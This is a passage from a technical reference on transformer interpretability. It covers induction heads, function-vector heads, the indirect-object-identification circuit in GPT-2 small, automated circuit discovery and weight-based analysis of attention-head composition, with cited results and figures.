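The full textbook circuit accounts for about a third of the effect. Its weakest part is the query, which it takes directly from the current token. The score rose to 76 percent when the queries and keys could use the last three tokens and all the first-layer heads could contribute through their average attention. Matching on more than one token makes sense, because a repeat of "D urs" is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a repeat of "urs" alone. The best versions reached 86 percent with a fairly specific hypothesis and 91 percent with a looser one. So the route that Elhage and colleagues read from the weights probably exists in this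 model too, but it is one of several that feed the same gate.

### Why the method does not carry over to larger models

Even with this complication, induction in a small attention-only model is about the easiest case for reading a route from weights. Without MLPs, token embeddings reach the second layer through a few matrix products, and with two layers there are few paths to check. Matching and copying are also unusually easy to recognise because both map a token to itself, so a researcher knows in advance what the tables should look like. A gate that opened for sarcastic sentences, for example, would have no such predictable pattern.

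MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard Transformer. Once they have changed the residual stream, W_E no longer describes what a later head reads, so the vocabulary tables no longer have a straightforward interpretation. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs.

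They also saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, which the small models did not. An earlier head there attends to previous copies of the current token and brings back their position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and uses it as its query. On repeated text this looks the same as the first mechanism, but it runs through query composition, so a search for key composition could miss it. (A later section describes a failed search for key composition in GPT-2's weights.)

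Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads in larger models by their behaviour. A head qualifies if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token last time and raises the logit of the token it attends to. This definition makes induction heads easy to find in any model, but it doesn't explain how they work.

### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

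In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions by using what is already in its input. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They hypothesized that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size.

They followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on, since e^0.4 is about 1.5. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models developed neither the larger difference nor induction heads.

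That is a correlation, and other things may have changed at the same time. So Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This change gives a single layer information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With this information, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The experiment is good evidence that lack of access to the previous token had limited the small models, though mechanisms other than induction heads could use the same access.

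The most direct evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. Their own rating of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
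| They contribute the majority | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

One head in a 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences and also attended to the matching word when a text repeated a sentence in another language. Another head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one. These heads show that induction can be more abstract than literal copying, but a few examples are little evidence of what share of in-context learning comes from induction.

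### Function-vector heads

Much of the interest in in-context learning concerns few-shot prompts, where a model sees a few solved examples and has to solve the next one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads as possible explanations for this ability. An FV head writes a vector that represents the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which adding an antonym vector makes a model produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt.

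To find FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They ran this denoising test on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and compared the top 2 percent of heads by FV score with the top 2 percent by induction score. The two groups had no overlap in seven models and 5 to 15 percent overlap in the other five. The scores were still related, since FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

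Earlier ablation studies had not controlled for that relation. At first, Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the test but spared the top FV heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy a lot, and the gap between the effects of removing the two types grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

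The result changed when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing FV heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper therefore comes from using the same name for two abilities.

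The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because Yin and Steinhardt chose FV heads by their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They used different tasks for choosing and testing, but a head that affects one set of few-shot tasks is still likely to affect another. Their result is strong evidence that few-shot accuracy in larger models does not depend much on heads that only do induction. It is weaker evidence about induction heads that also act as FV heads, which the second test left intact.

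Later work supports the split but qualifies it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found it again in a standard model, in one that gained layers during training and in one that ran the same layers repeatedly. But removing larger shares of the induction heads hurt the second and third models more than the standard one on both measures, so the balance depends on architecture as well as size. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found that some of the task-sensitive heads in three Pythia models (a family with public training checkpoints) push against the correct answer, so ablating the whole group combines the effects of removing helpful and harmful heads.

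*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) set the output of the top induction head to zero in small open models and measured how much copying ability fell. In Pythia-70M the copying score fell by 1.41, but zeroing the whole MLP block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. A large ablation effect therefore cannot by itself identify attention as the main mechanism. The result also does not place the MLP on the induction route, because an MLP block is a much larger part of the network than one head, and removing it can disrupt a great deal besides copying.

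### How the circuit forms in training

In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became FV heads had first scored high on induction, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex FV mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. They favour the first explanation because FV heads with low induction scores matter so much, but they did not test whether FV heads would still form if induction heads were missing during training.

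Induction heads appear suddenly during training, and in 2024 *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues) still described their emergence as poorly understood. Competition from easier solutions seems to be part of the explanation. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained Transformers on sequences where each token depends on the one before. The networks first learned how common each token was in the sequence. This delayed the better solution, learning which token tended to follow which, until a rapid transition later in training.

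*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the training of a small model to 19 quantities, three of which make up an induction head. The loss fell when those three grew. The head formed slightly faster when the other 16 were left out of training, so in this setting it could form without them.

Induction heads can emerge suddenly without a sudden cause in the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to the heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run. The researchers also swapped samples from other stages into the window where the heads emerge. Influential samples from any stage worked better than random ones, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the samples in the window. They conclude that the effect builds up steadily until it crosses a threshold.

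The first induction heads to form do not always persist. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined three models with about 1 billion active parameters, each at ten points in training. Two thirds of the final induction heads were in place within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training. Yet of all the heads that passed the test either when induction first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third passed both times. The sets are so small that one head can change this fraction considerably, but some heads did change a lot. One head in the OLMoE model initially gave the correct token 165 times the baseline attention, but only 3 times the baseline by the end.

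Ablation showed that such heads no longer contributed to induction if they had turned into attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. Those that had come to attend to earlier copies of the current token still contributed, although they no longer looked like induction heads. Searching the finished model by attention pattern would therefore leave them out of the circuit.

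## How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Researchers could read induction from the weights of small attention-only models, but GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) therefore relied mainly on interventions to trace how the model completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI) because the right continuation, "Mary", is the indirect object.

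Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3 percent of them, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. A model can get this result by finding the name that occurs twice and outputting the other one. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this.

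### From the repeated name to the answer

The main route through the circuit begins at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads there attend to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Inhibition heads at the last token, "to", attend to the second "John" and copy this signal from it. Name-mover heads, also at "to", form their queries partly from the signal, which lowers their attention to "John". They therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

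Induction heads, with help from previous-token heads, also signal that "John" is a repeat. At the second "John", they attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Normally they would then predict "went" again, but here the inhibition heads use their output to detect the repeat.

In this circuit, the name movers carry the answer to the last position. The inhibition heads use query composition to control where the name movers take it from, and get their own signal from the earlier heads through value composition.

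### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find these groups in reverse order. They took the replacement outputs from prompts with the same template but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

With the final logits as the receiver, patching three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, caused a large drop in the logit difference. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the right name. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the residual vector at a name by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

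Wang and colleagues next used the name movers' queries as the receiver. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect, and patching all four together moved attention back toward the first "John". They did not patch the name movers' keys or values. They reasoned that the values just copy tokens, and that the key at "Mary" probably contains little about the task because it comes so early in the sentence. That is plausible, but it leaves two of the name movers' three inputs untested.

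Wang and colleagues patched into the inhibition heads' values and found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Patching into the inhibition heads' keys, they found three more heads, whose attention was less regular. Finally, they patched into the induction heads' keys and found two previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues had described another induction mechanism in GPT-2 that works through queries, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on the induction heads' queries in this task.

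### What the inhibition heads pass on

The inhibition heads' output might conceivably cause the later heads to output "Mary". To find out what the inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with what the same heads produced on altered sentences. Some alterations changed the token signal (which name was repeated), and others changed the position signal (which of the two opening positions held the repeated name). The table gives the logit difference between the right and wrong names for the original sentence.

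| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

In the middle row, the replacement output comes from a sentence about Sue and Tom. It contains nothing about Mary or John, but the model still prefers "Mary" by 2.45, or 69 percent of the usual difference. If the replacement also points to the other opening position, the model switches to "John", although "John" did not occur in the replacement's source sentence. This is strong evidence that the inhibition heads route the answer rather than carry it. They mostly pass on a position to avoid, and the name movers get the name itself from the original sentence.

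The sum 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token fits the six results with an average error of 7 percent of the normal logit difference. Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the token variable is 0 for unrelated names. The position signal seems to be relative, because adding text at the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged.

The position signal probably comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position information in their output lowered the logit difference at least 88 percent as much as changing the inhibition heads' output did. Changing only the name had less than 8 percent of that effect. Wang and colleagues did not have time to check these roles in the weights. Later researchers looked for the inhibition signal there, and the next section describes their work.

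### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 percent of it.

This score applies only to the heads, because all the MLPs were left intact. Replacing the first MLP's output with its average reversed the sign of the logit difference. Replacing the output of any one later MLP this way had little effect, but replacing all the later ones together lowered the difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between positions and leaves out some of the processing that the model needs.

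A circuit can also score high on faithfulness without containing everything relevant. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit with 13 heads, leaving out the backup and negative heads described below and some of the less regular ones. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, so it scored better than the 26-head circuit.

They therefore added a test of completeness, which asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are missing from both. For a set K of heads in the circuit C, with M for the full model and F for the average logit difference, they computed

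incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The score should be small for every K. For the larger circuit, it was small when K was a random set or a whole group, such as all the name movers. The smaller circuit did much worse on these sets. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst K one head at a time, the larger circuit's score reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The two sides of the formula differ only in the heads outside the circuit, so some of those heads must matter a great deal for the sets this search found. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not identify what the circuit was missing.

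Minimality requires each head in the circuit to affect the logit difference after some set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but the standard was low. Each changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value, and the two weakest changed it by only 0.04.

All of these tests use prompts in which only one name is repeated. Since the circuit depends on detecting a repeat, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it preferred the wrong name only 0.4 percent of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors.

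The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a weakness of the model, which supports the general account. But this did not test whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on these prompts. The inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern the original analysis does not cover. Wang and colleagues add that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

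GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on ordinary IOI prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent. This may not be comparable with the earlier 99.3 percent, which is the share of prompts where the correct name has a higher logit than the other name, even if a third token has a higher logit than both.

### Backup and negative name movers

Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, although it was expected to destroy the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching without them, they found that other heads had taken over. They labelled eight of these backup name movers. Four behave much like the ordinary name movers even in the intact model, while the others have more varied attention patterns. They suggest that dropout may be the cause, because it switches off random parts of a network during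 training and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

Two other heads, called negative name movers, attend to the same names as the name movers but lower the logits of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. After the name movers were removed, the negative heads lowered the right answer's logit less than before, and one began to raise it, which explains part of the recovery.

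When a researcher ablates a name mover, both effects make it look less important than it is. Backup heads can also look unimportant, because removing one while the name movers still work may change very little. Removing a negative head makes the model look better at the task, so a researcher who keeps only the heads that improve performance would miss it.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a way to find backup heads. They ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They score the ranking by AUC, which is 1 if every known backup ranks above every other head and about 0.5 for a random order. Their method scored 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage,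 the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage.

The high score is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had also picked the eight backups by their effect after the name movers were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the heads found by their method at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, which is better evidence that these heads cause the recovery. The method still requires a researcher to know the main heads in advance. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring individual heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant head.

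### Automated searches for circuits

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which edges connect each component to all later ones. Starting at the output and working backward, it tries each incoming edge in turn:

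1. It replaces the signal on the edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt.
2. It measures how far the output probabilities of the remaining graph are from those of the full model, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if they are identical.
3. It deletes the edge permanently if this distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, and otherwise restores it.

On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the IOI task, one run kept only heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Across a range of thresholds, ACDC recovered that circuit's edges with an AUC of 0.869. The AUC fell to 0.539 when ACDC replaced signals with zeros instead of signals from a corrupted prompt, and to 0.589 when it used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence.

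ACDC missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low. It can also miss backup heads, because it tests one edge at a time. If either of two heads can do a job alone, ACDC may delete the first one it tests, since the other can still do the job, and then keep the second. The resulting circuit would work but wouldn't show the redundancy. The AUC also measures agreement with a circuit drawn by hand, and Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

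Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead adjust all heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a number G between 0 and 1:

gated output(i) = G × Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ

Researchers add these gates to the model as a measuring tool, unlike the gates a model learns in training. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser chooses the values of G that help the model best predict the text of a task. A value near 1 could mean the head is useful or makes no difference. To distinguish these cases, Nam and colleagues fit the gates again from the same starting point, once with a slight push toward 1 and once with a slight push toward 0.

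| Role of the head | Gate when pushed toward 1 | Gate when pushed toward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | near 1 | near 1 |
| Interfering | near 0 | near 0 |
| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 |

Researchers tested four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on syntax, common sense and mathematics. Ablating heads generally had the effect expected from their labels. But the labels often changed when the researchers repeated the procedure with a different random seed. On the syntax task, 68 to 73 percent of heads were labelled facilitating in at least one of ten fits, but at most 1.5 percent were labelled facilitating in all ten. In mathematics, 18 to 38 percent were labelled facilitating in all ten fits.

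Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several overlapping circuits, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. A single fit may therefore find a circuit that works but isn't the one the intact model relies on most. Setting a gate to 0 also amounts to zero ablation, so it has the same drawbacks. Nam and colleagues did not apply the method to the IOI task, so their results are not evidence for or against the circuit in GPT-2 small.

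A second version of the method fits gates to preserve one ability while removing another. In one test, the researchers fitted gates to keep a model's ability to infer a task from examples but remove its ability to follow a written instruction. On a task left out of the fitting, turning singular words into plurals, accuracy with examples fell from 98 to 92 percent, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98 to 0. Gates fitted to do the reverse were less selective. They reduced accuracy with examples to 0, but also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21 percent.

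### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

The 87 percent faithfulness of the IOI circuit depends partly on how Wang and colleagues switched off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in what they replaced (whole components or single connections), what they put in its place, and whether they did this at every token position. Miller and colleagues varied such choices on published circuits, including the IOI circuit, and found that seemingly unimportant changes strongly affected the scores.

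One reason is that different ablations remove different information. Wang and colleagues took their averages from prompts with three unrelated names. Averages from ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved anything that all those prompts share, including the fact that a name is repeated, so the circuit would have had less to detect.

Another reason is that Wang and colleagues described particular connections between heads but tested faithfulness by switching off whole heads. The heads in the circuit could still send information to each other along connections outside the circuit. Replacing the signal on every such connection would block these routes. A faithfulness score therefore applies to a circuit together with an ablation method, and comparing two circuits is only fair if both were tested in the same way.

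The size of a circuit also depends on how faithful it is required to be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an automated search on the IOI task needed 1,000 edges to reach 85 percent faithfulness in a standard model, 4,000 to reach 90 percent and 16,000 to reach 95 percent. In a model with adversarial training, it needed 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 edges for the same targets. The two models' circuits are therefore the same size at 85 percent, but the standard model's is eight times as large at 95 percent.

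### Small networks that solve the task without a gate

GPT-2 small learned the IOI task as a by-product of predicting text. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny networks on that task alone. Each input consists of a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them and an end marker, and the network has to output the name that is not repeated. Six possible names give 60 different inputs.

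A network with one layer and one head gave each name a probability of about 0.5, while a network with one layer and two heads got every input right. The first of the two heads attends to both opening names and raises both logits. The second head's output mostly raises the right name's logit and lowers the wrong one's. In idealised numbers, the first head adds 1 to both logits, and the second adds 1 to the right name's logit and subtracts 1 from the other, so the right name ends with 2 and the wrong name with 0.

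Neither head can act like an inhibition head, because in a single layer the score that the last position gives to an opening name depends only on that name, its position and the end marker. A later repeat can reduce the attention to both opening names, but it cannot change the ratio between them. The network can still solve the task if one head copies both opening names and the other attends to the repeat and subtracts that name. Adhikari's results roughly fit this. When all names had the same embedding, the second head attended mainly to the position of the repeat, but its behaviour on real names was more complicated than plain subtraction.

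Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because those models have to do many other things. The comparison is only partly fair, since the names are always in the same places in the tiny network's inputs, whereas GPT-2 small has to handle varied sentences. Every training batch contained all 60 inputs, so perfect accuracy does not show that the network could handle a new one. The experiment does show that correct answers on a simple version of the task are not evidence of a gate.

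Adhikari also trained a network with two layers of one head each. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percent, compared with 93 percent for the values and 27 percent for the keys. The drops were largest for queries and values, the two kinds of composition on the main route in GPT-2 small, although the paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to queries and keys.

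## Reading connections between attention heads from the weights

Wang and colleagues found the name-choice circuit in GPT-2 small by intervening on activations, so their results depend on the prompts they chose. The weights are the same for every prompt. If an inhibition head controls where a name mover attends, the inhibition head's OV matrix should write in directions that the name mover's QK matrix reads, and researchers should be able to check this without running the model. So far, this method has worked better for confirming known routes than for finding new ones.

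### Only the products have meaning

A head's attention score is the inner product of a query vector and a key vector, apart from a fixed scaling. If the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), the score is 3 + 2 = 5. A second network could have different query and key weights that turn the same tokens into the query (3, 2) and the key (3, −2). The score is still 9 − 4 = 5. The key's second number has changed sign, but the head behaves exactly as before.

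In general, for any invertible matrices M and N,

(M W_Q)ᵀ (M⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ W_K = W_QK

(W_O N⁻¹)(N W_V) = W_O W_V = W_OV

where M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M. The first section described this ambiguity for query and key weights. Value and output weights have it too, so most of the methods below start from the QK and OV matrices.

Many newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position. The rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, so M leaves the scores unchanged only if applying it before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. For a head of size 64 in which every dimension rotates, M then has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. But the head now has a different QK matrix for each distance between two tokens, which makes its gate harder to read.

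### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly an earlier head feeds a later one with the formula

composition score = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the OV matrix of the earlier head, the writer. R comes from the later head, the reader, and is its OV matrix for value composition, its QK matrix for key composition and its transposed QK matrix for query composition. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if R maps every direction in which the writer writes to zero, and it cannot exceed 1.

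Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested the score on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones.

The score can miss a connection partly because it averages over everything the two heads do. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 directions of a 768-dimensional stream. Suppose one head writes in 64 directions and another reads from 64, all with equal strength. If the directions are random, they overlap slightly, and the score is about 0.036. If one direction matches perfectly and the other 63 are random, the score rises only to about 0.039. Ordinary variation between unrelated heads could easily hide this difference.

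### Splitting a head into components

Merullo and colleagues' remedy is singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

W = s₀ u₀ v₀ᵀ + s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃ u₆₃ v₆₃ᵀ

The singular value decomposition splits an OV matrix into terms, each of which reads the stream along one direction v and writes along one direction u, with strength s. The reading directions are orthogonal to each other, and so are the writing directions. If no two strengths are equal, this split is unique apart from signs. The matrices M and N do not affect the split, because it is computed from the product.

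The researcher can then compute the composition score for one component at a time. Suppose a writer has two components with strengths 3 and 1, and the reader reads only the direction of the second. The whole writer has norm √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, so its score is 1/3.16 ≈ 0.32. Taken separately, the first component scores 0 and the second scores 1. In the example with 64 directions, the matching component scores 0.125 and the others about 0.036, so the channel is now easy to see.

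Merullo and colleagues examined one case of each kind of composition. In their notation, 8.6 is head 6 in layer 8, and 8.6.2 is component 2 of that head, counting from 0.

| Composition | Writer | Reader | Components that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | duplicate-token head 3.0 | inhibition head 7.9 | 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 |
| Query | inhibition head 8.6 | name mover 9.9 | 8.6.2 |
| Key | previous-token head 4.11 | induction head 5.5 | none |

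The score of component 8.6.2 was 5 standard deviations above the average for its head. The other three inhibition heads also each had one dominant component.

Wang and colleagues had found the key-composition route by path patching, so it exists even though no component stands out as an outlier. An induction head has to recognise any repeated token, and a token's identity probably takes many directions to encode, which would keep any single component from standing out. An inhibition signal that only distinguishes the first name from the second can fit into one direction. If this explanation is right, splitting heads into components finds simple signals but misses those that take many directions to encode.

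### Testing the components

A high score shows that two matrices fit together, but not that the model uses the connection. To test this, Merullo and colleagues set one component's strength to zero and ran the edited model on prompts from the name-choice task. They measured the inhibition score, the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Removing the top component of an inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7 to 14 percent, although editing head 7.3 had little effect.

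These drops are small, but three other inhibition heads were still working each time. In a second, more informative test, the researchers kept only the top-scoring component of each inhibition head, and the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only component 0, the strongest in each head, it fell to 0.04. So the components that matter for this task could be picked out by composition score but not by strength alone.

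Merullo and colleagues also replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction in which component 8.10.1 writes. The sign of the multiple determined whether the name mover avoided the first name or the second, even though the replacement contained nothing from the prompt. This result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the inhibition heads mostly pass on a position, and it locates that signal in a particular direction of the residual stream.

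However, interventions on a few directions can mislead. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching a subspace may change the answer through a different mechanism than it appears to. To address this, Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition components between prompts that differed very little. The patch removed 97.5 percent of the logit difference and switched the answer in 35 percent of cases. The corresponding figures were −8 and 0 percent for a baseline from Makelov and colleagues, and 111.5 and 45.1 percent for a direction optimised for the task. Patching the components found in the weights was therefore nearly as effective as patching the optimised direction, which is good evidence that those components carry much of the signal.

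The same channel also affects a different task. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects to buy, then the same list reordered with one object missing, which the model had to name. Setting three inhibition components together could direct the name mover to a chosen item in the list. Setting them according to the right answer's position raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent for three objects. Accuracy for eight objects reached about 51 percent, roughly what the unedited model achieved with four. At around nine or ten objects, the regions belonging to different items became small and fragmented. The method requires knowing the answer's position in advance, so it tests what the channel can control but can't be used to repair the model.

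### How much depended on the known circuit

Merullo and colleagues state that their method can predict interactions between heads from the weights alone, but in their main experiments they already knew which heads interact and what each does. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. With 64 components per writing head, that makes about 608,000 scores for each kind of composition. Someone searching without prior knowledge would need to establish how often unrelated heads produce outliers as large as the one for 8.6.2.

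An appendix describes how to find the name-choice circuit without running the model. The search starts from component 7.9.6, already known to belong to an inhibition head, and looks for heads that compose with it in either direction. Many heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit stand out much more clearly than they do with the undivided matrices. This shows that a circuit can be extended from a known starting point using the weights, but earlier interventions had supplied that starting point, and the researchers judged by eye how clearly the heads stood out.

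In a fairer test, also in the appendix, Merullo and colleagues looked for any component that composes strongly with the QK matrix of name mover head 9.9. They found four heads that earlier work had not connected with it. Component 8.3.0 had the highest composition score, above every inhibition head. Yet it was almost irrelevant to the task head 9.9 is known for, since removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

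The researchers had to run the model on text to find out what 8.3 does. The head seemed to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave the noun about 35 percent of its attention if the noun suited the verb and about 5 percent if it did not. Adding a large multiple of the output direction of 8.3.0 to the stream raised the name mover's attention to the word that 8.3 attended to, but inconsistently and only from 9 to 12 percent on average. Composition scores identified a connection worth investigating, but did not show when the model uses it or what for.

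### Reading what a head copies

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) analyzes individual heads rather than the connections between them. Its method, MAPS, looks for known relations in the output table W_U W_OV W_E from the section on induction heads. This table shows how much each attended token would raise every logit.

To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, MAPS takes pairs such as France and Paris and checks whether "Paris" is among the head's top-scoring outputs for "France". The head's relation score is the share of pairs that pass. For most relations, the target must be in the top 10 of about 50,000 tokens, or in the top 25 of about 130,000 for Llama 3.1. If at least 15 percent of the pairs pass, Elhelo and Geva count the head as implementing the relation. The same procedure with the signs reversed finds heads that suppress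 a relation. They applied MAPS to 20 relations in six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

This table leaves out everything that earlier layers do to a token, so it might not predict how the head behaves on real text. To check, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last word. In Llama 3.1 8B, when the head could attend only to the word itself, the correlation between the scores from the weights and those from the outputs was 0.85 for capitals and 0.90 for antonyms. With normal attention, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.86. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 with normal attention, and for matching products with companies it was below 0.5 in both conditions.

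Elhelo and Geva also tested whether the highest-scoring heads have a causal effect by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives accuracy for one of their models, and the last column shows how removing the same heads affects control tasks.

| Relation | Intact | Its heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
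| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% → 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the method finds heads the model needs for those relations and little else. Removing the heads in the third row did a good deal of damage elsewhere, so they probably serve other functions too.

The results show that, for many simple relations between single tokens, vocabulary tables still predict what heads do in much larger models, even though MLPs can make the tables hard to interpret. Because the researcher has to list these relations in advance, Elhelo and Geva also had GPT-4o describe each head's most prominent mappings. This produced descriptions for 62 percent of heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B.

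However, MAPS leaves out the QK matrix, so it finds what this reference calls carriers, but not gates. It can show that a head would promote "Paris" if it attended to "France", but not what would make the head attend there.

### Adding one forward pass

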